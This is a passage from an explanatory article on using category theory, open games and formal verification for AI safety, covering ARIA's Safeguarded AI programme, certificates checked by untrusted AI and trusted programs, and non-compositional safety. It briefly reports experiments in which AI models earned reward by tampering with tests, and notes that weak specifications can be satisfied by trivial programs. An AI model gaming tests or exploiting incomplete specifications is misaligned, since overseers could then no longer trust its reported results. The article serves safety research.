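Interest in applying category theory to safety extends beyond open games. Alignment researchers and category theorists held a summit in 2021, and the British government's research agency ARIA later made a much larger commitment. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees for software and for computer-controlled physical systems such as energy grids. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

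ARIA originally hoped to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade the world to deploy such AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". It has since cancelled a plan to develop its own machine-learning capabilities, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that many of these capabilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme then moved its planned applications towards cybersecurity, and it now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

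The programme kept category theory through both changes. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the bet that makes the programme's theoretical goals achievable. Real systems combine software, physical processes and chance, and engineers use a different mathematical language for each. Ammann wants a common language in which people and AI systems can combine models of all three. ARIA has funded several category theory projects for this purpose, including one on string diagrams for probabilistic logic.

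A researcher who has a model still needs a specification, which states what the system must do, and a certificate, which is evidence that the system does it. A specification could set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A certificate may be hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI system can search for one and a small trusted program can check it.

ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, and in early December 2026 it was still accepting proposals for software with machine-checked security proofs.

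All of this work is verification, and none of it is meant to define what an agent is. The "AI agents" in ARIA's plans are programs that write code and proofs. Master's method and the proposal for invariant preferences are also meant to guarantee behaviour. Only the supply-chain proposal is mainly about incentives, and the modeller still has to specify the players in it.

Verification can still affect incentives. In the experiments described earlier, models earned reward by tampering with the tests for their programs. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a program has to be correct in every case. However, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which may be incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Ammann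 accepts that as verification expands, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people have to inspect carefully.

### From composition to a safety decision

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether competing retailers may all use the same AI model to set their prices. To base the decision on an open game, somebody would have to do four things:

1. Divide the market into components and connect them correctly, including the hidden connection between retailers that use the same model.
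2. Describe how each component behaves, which includes giving the AI model a selection function or some other rule for choosing prices.
3. Work out from the parts what the whole market will do.
4. Show that the result matters for the decision, for example by showing that prices would rise enough to justify a ban.

Describing the AI model's behaviour is the weakest step. Composition mainly helps to calculate the behaviour of the whole system, and even a flawless calculation gives a wrong prediction if the selection function is wrong. Since AI models differ greatly in how often they cheat in the same scenarios, a regulator could not safely assume that a model would maximise its score. ARIA's researchers face a similar problem, and write in *SDCPNs* (2026) that guaranteeing the safety of an AI-controlled system is a modelling problem before it is an AI problem.

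The modeller could partly avoid this problem by connecting the AI model itself to the engine in place of a selection function. The regulator would then see how the model sets prices in the simulated market. But the result would cover only the situations in the simulation, and it might not hold for a new version of the model, which the supplier could release the following month.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally analyses how safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole. For instance, one program may be able to read a company's private files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Together they can leak the files. So nobody can certify components once and then combine them freely. This is consistent with the theory of open games, which never assumes that an equilibrium of a part survives in a larger game. Spera also gives an efficient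 method for working out which capabilities an agent can safely acquire in a particular deployment, so analysing the whole may still be practical.

### Is the mathematics worth the trouble?

AI safety researchers may be able to use open games without first learning a great deal of category theory. The CyberCat Institute argues that category theory should make a field's models composable and then play no further part. The staking model partly supports this view, since its code consists mostly of lists of inputs and outputs and can be read without knowing what a lens is. Users still have to learn some Haskell and understand which values travel backwards, and they may need an expert when the engine returns a surprising result.

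Another objection is that the results restate what people already knew. The main theorems show that open games have the same equilibria as ordinary games, and the staking analysis reproduces a known attack. The theorems are still needed, because a new way of writing games would be useless if it gave the wrong equilibria. Open games are supposed to make large models easier to build and change. In the staking model, for example, the modeller can change how validators get paid by editing one component, as long as its interface stays the same. To find out how much work this saves, two teams could build the same model, one with the engine and one with ordinary tools.

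The lack of tests on AI systems is a more serious objection. The institute's published proposals include no case in which an open game predicted what a language model would do. The institute responds that game theory and machine learning share mathematical foundations, which could eventually let researchers draw firmer conclusions about AI decision-makers than simulations allow. That remains a hope, but a first test need not be expensive. Researchers could build a small simulated market, use an open game to predict how much prices would rise if every seller relied on the same language model instead of different ones, and then run the market with real models to check the prediction.
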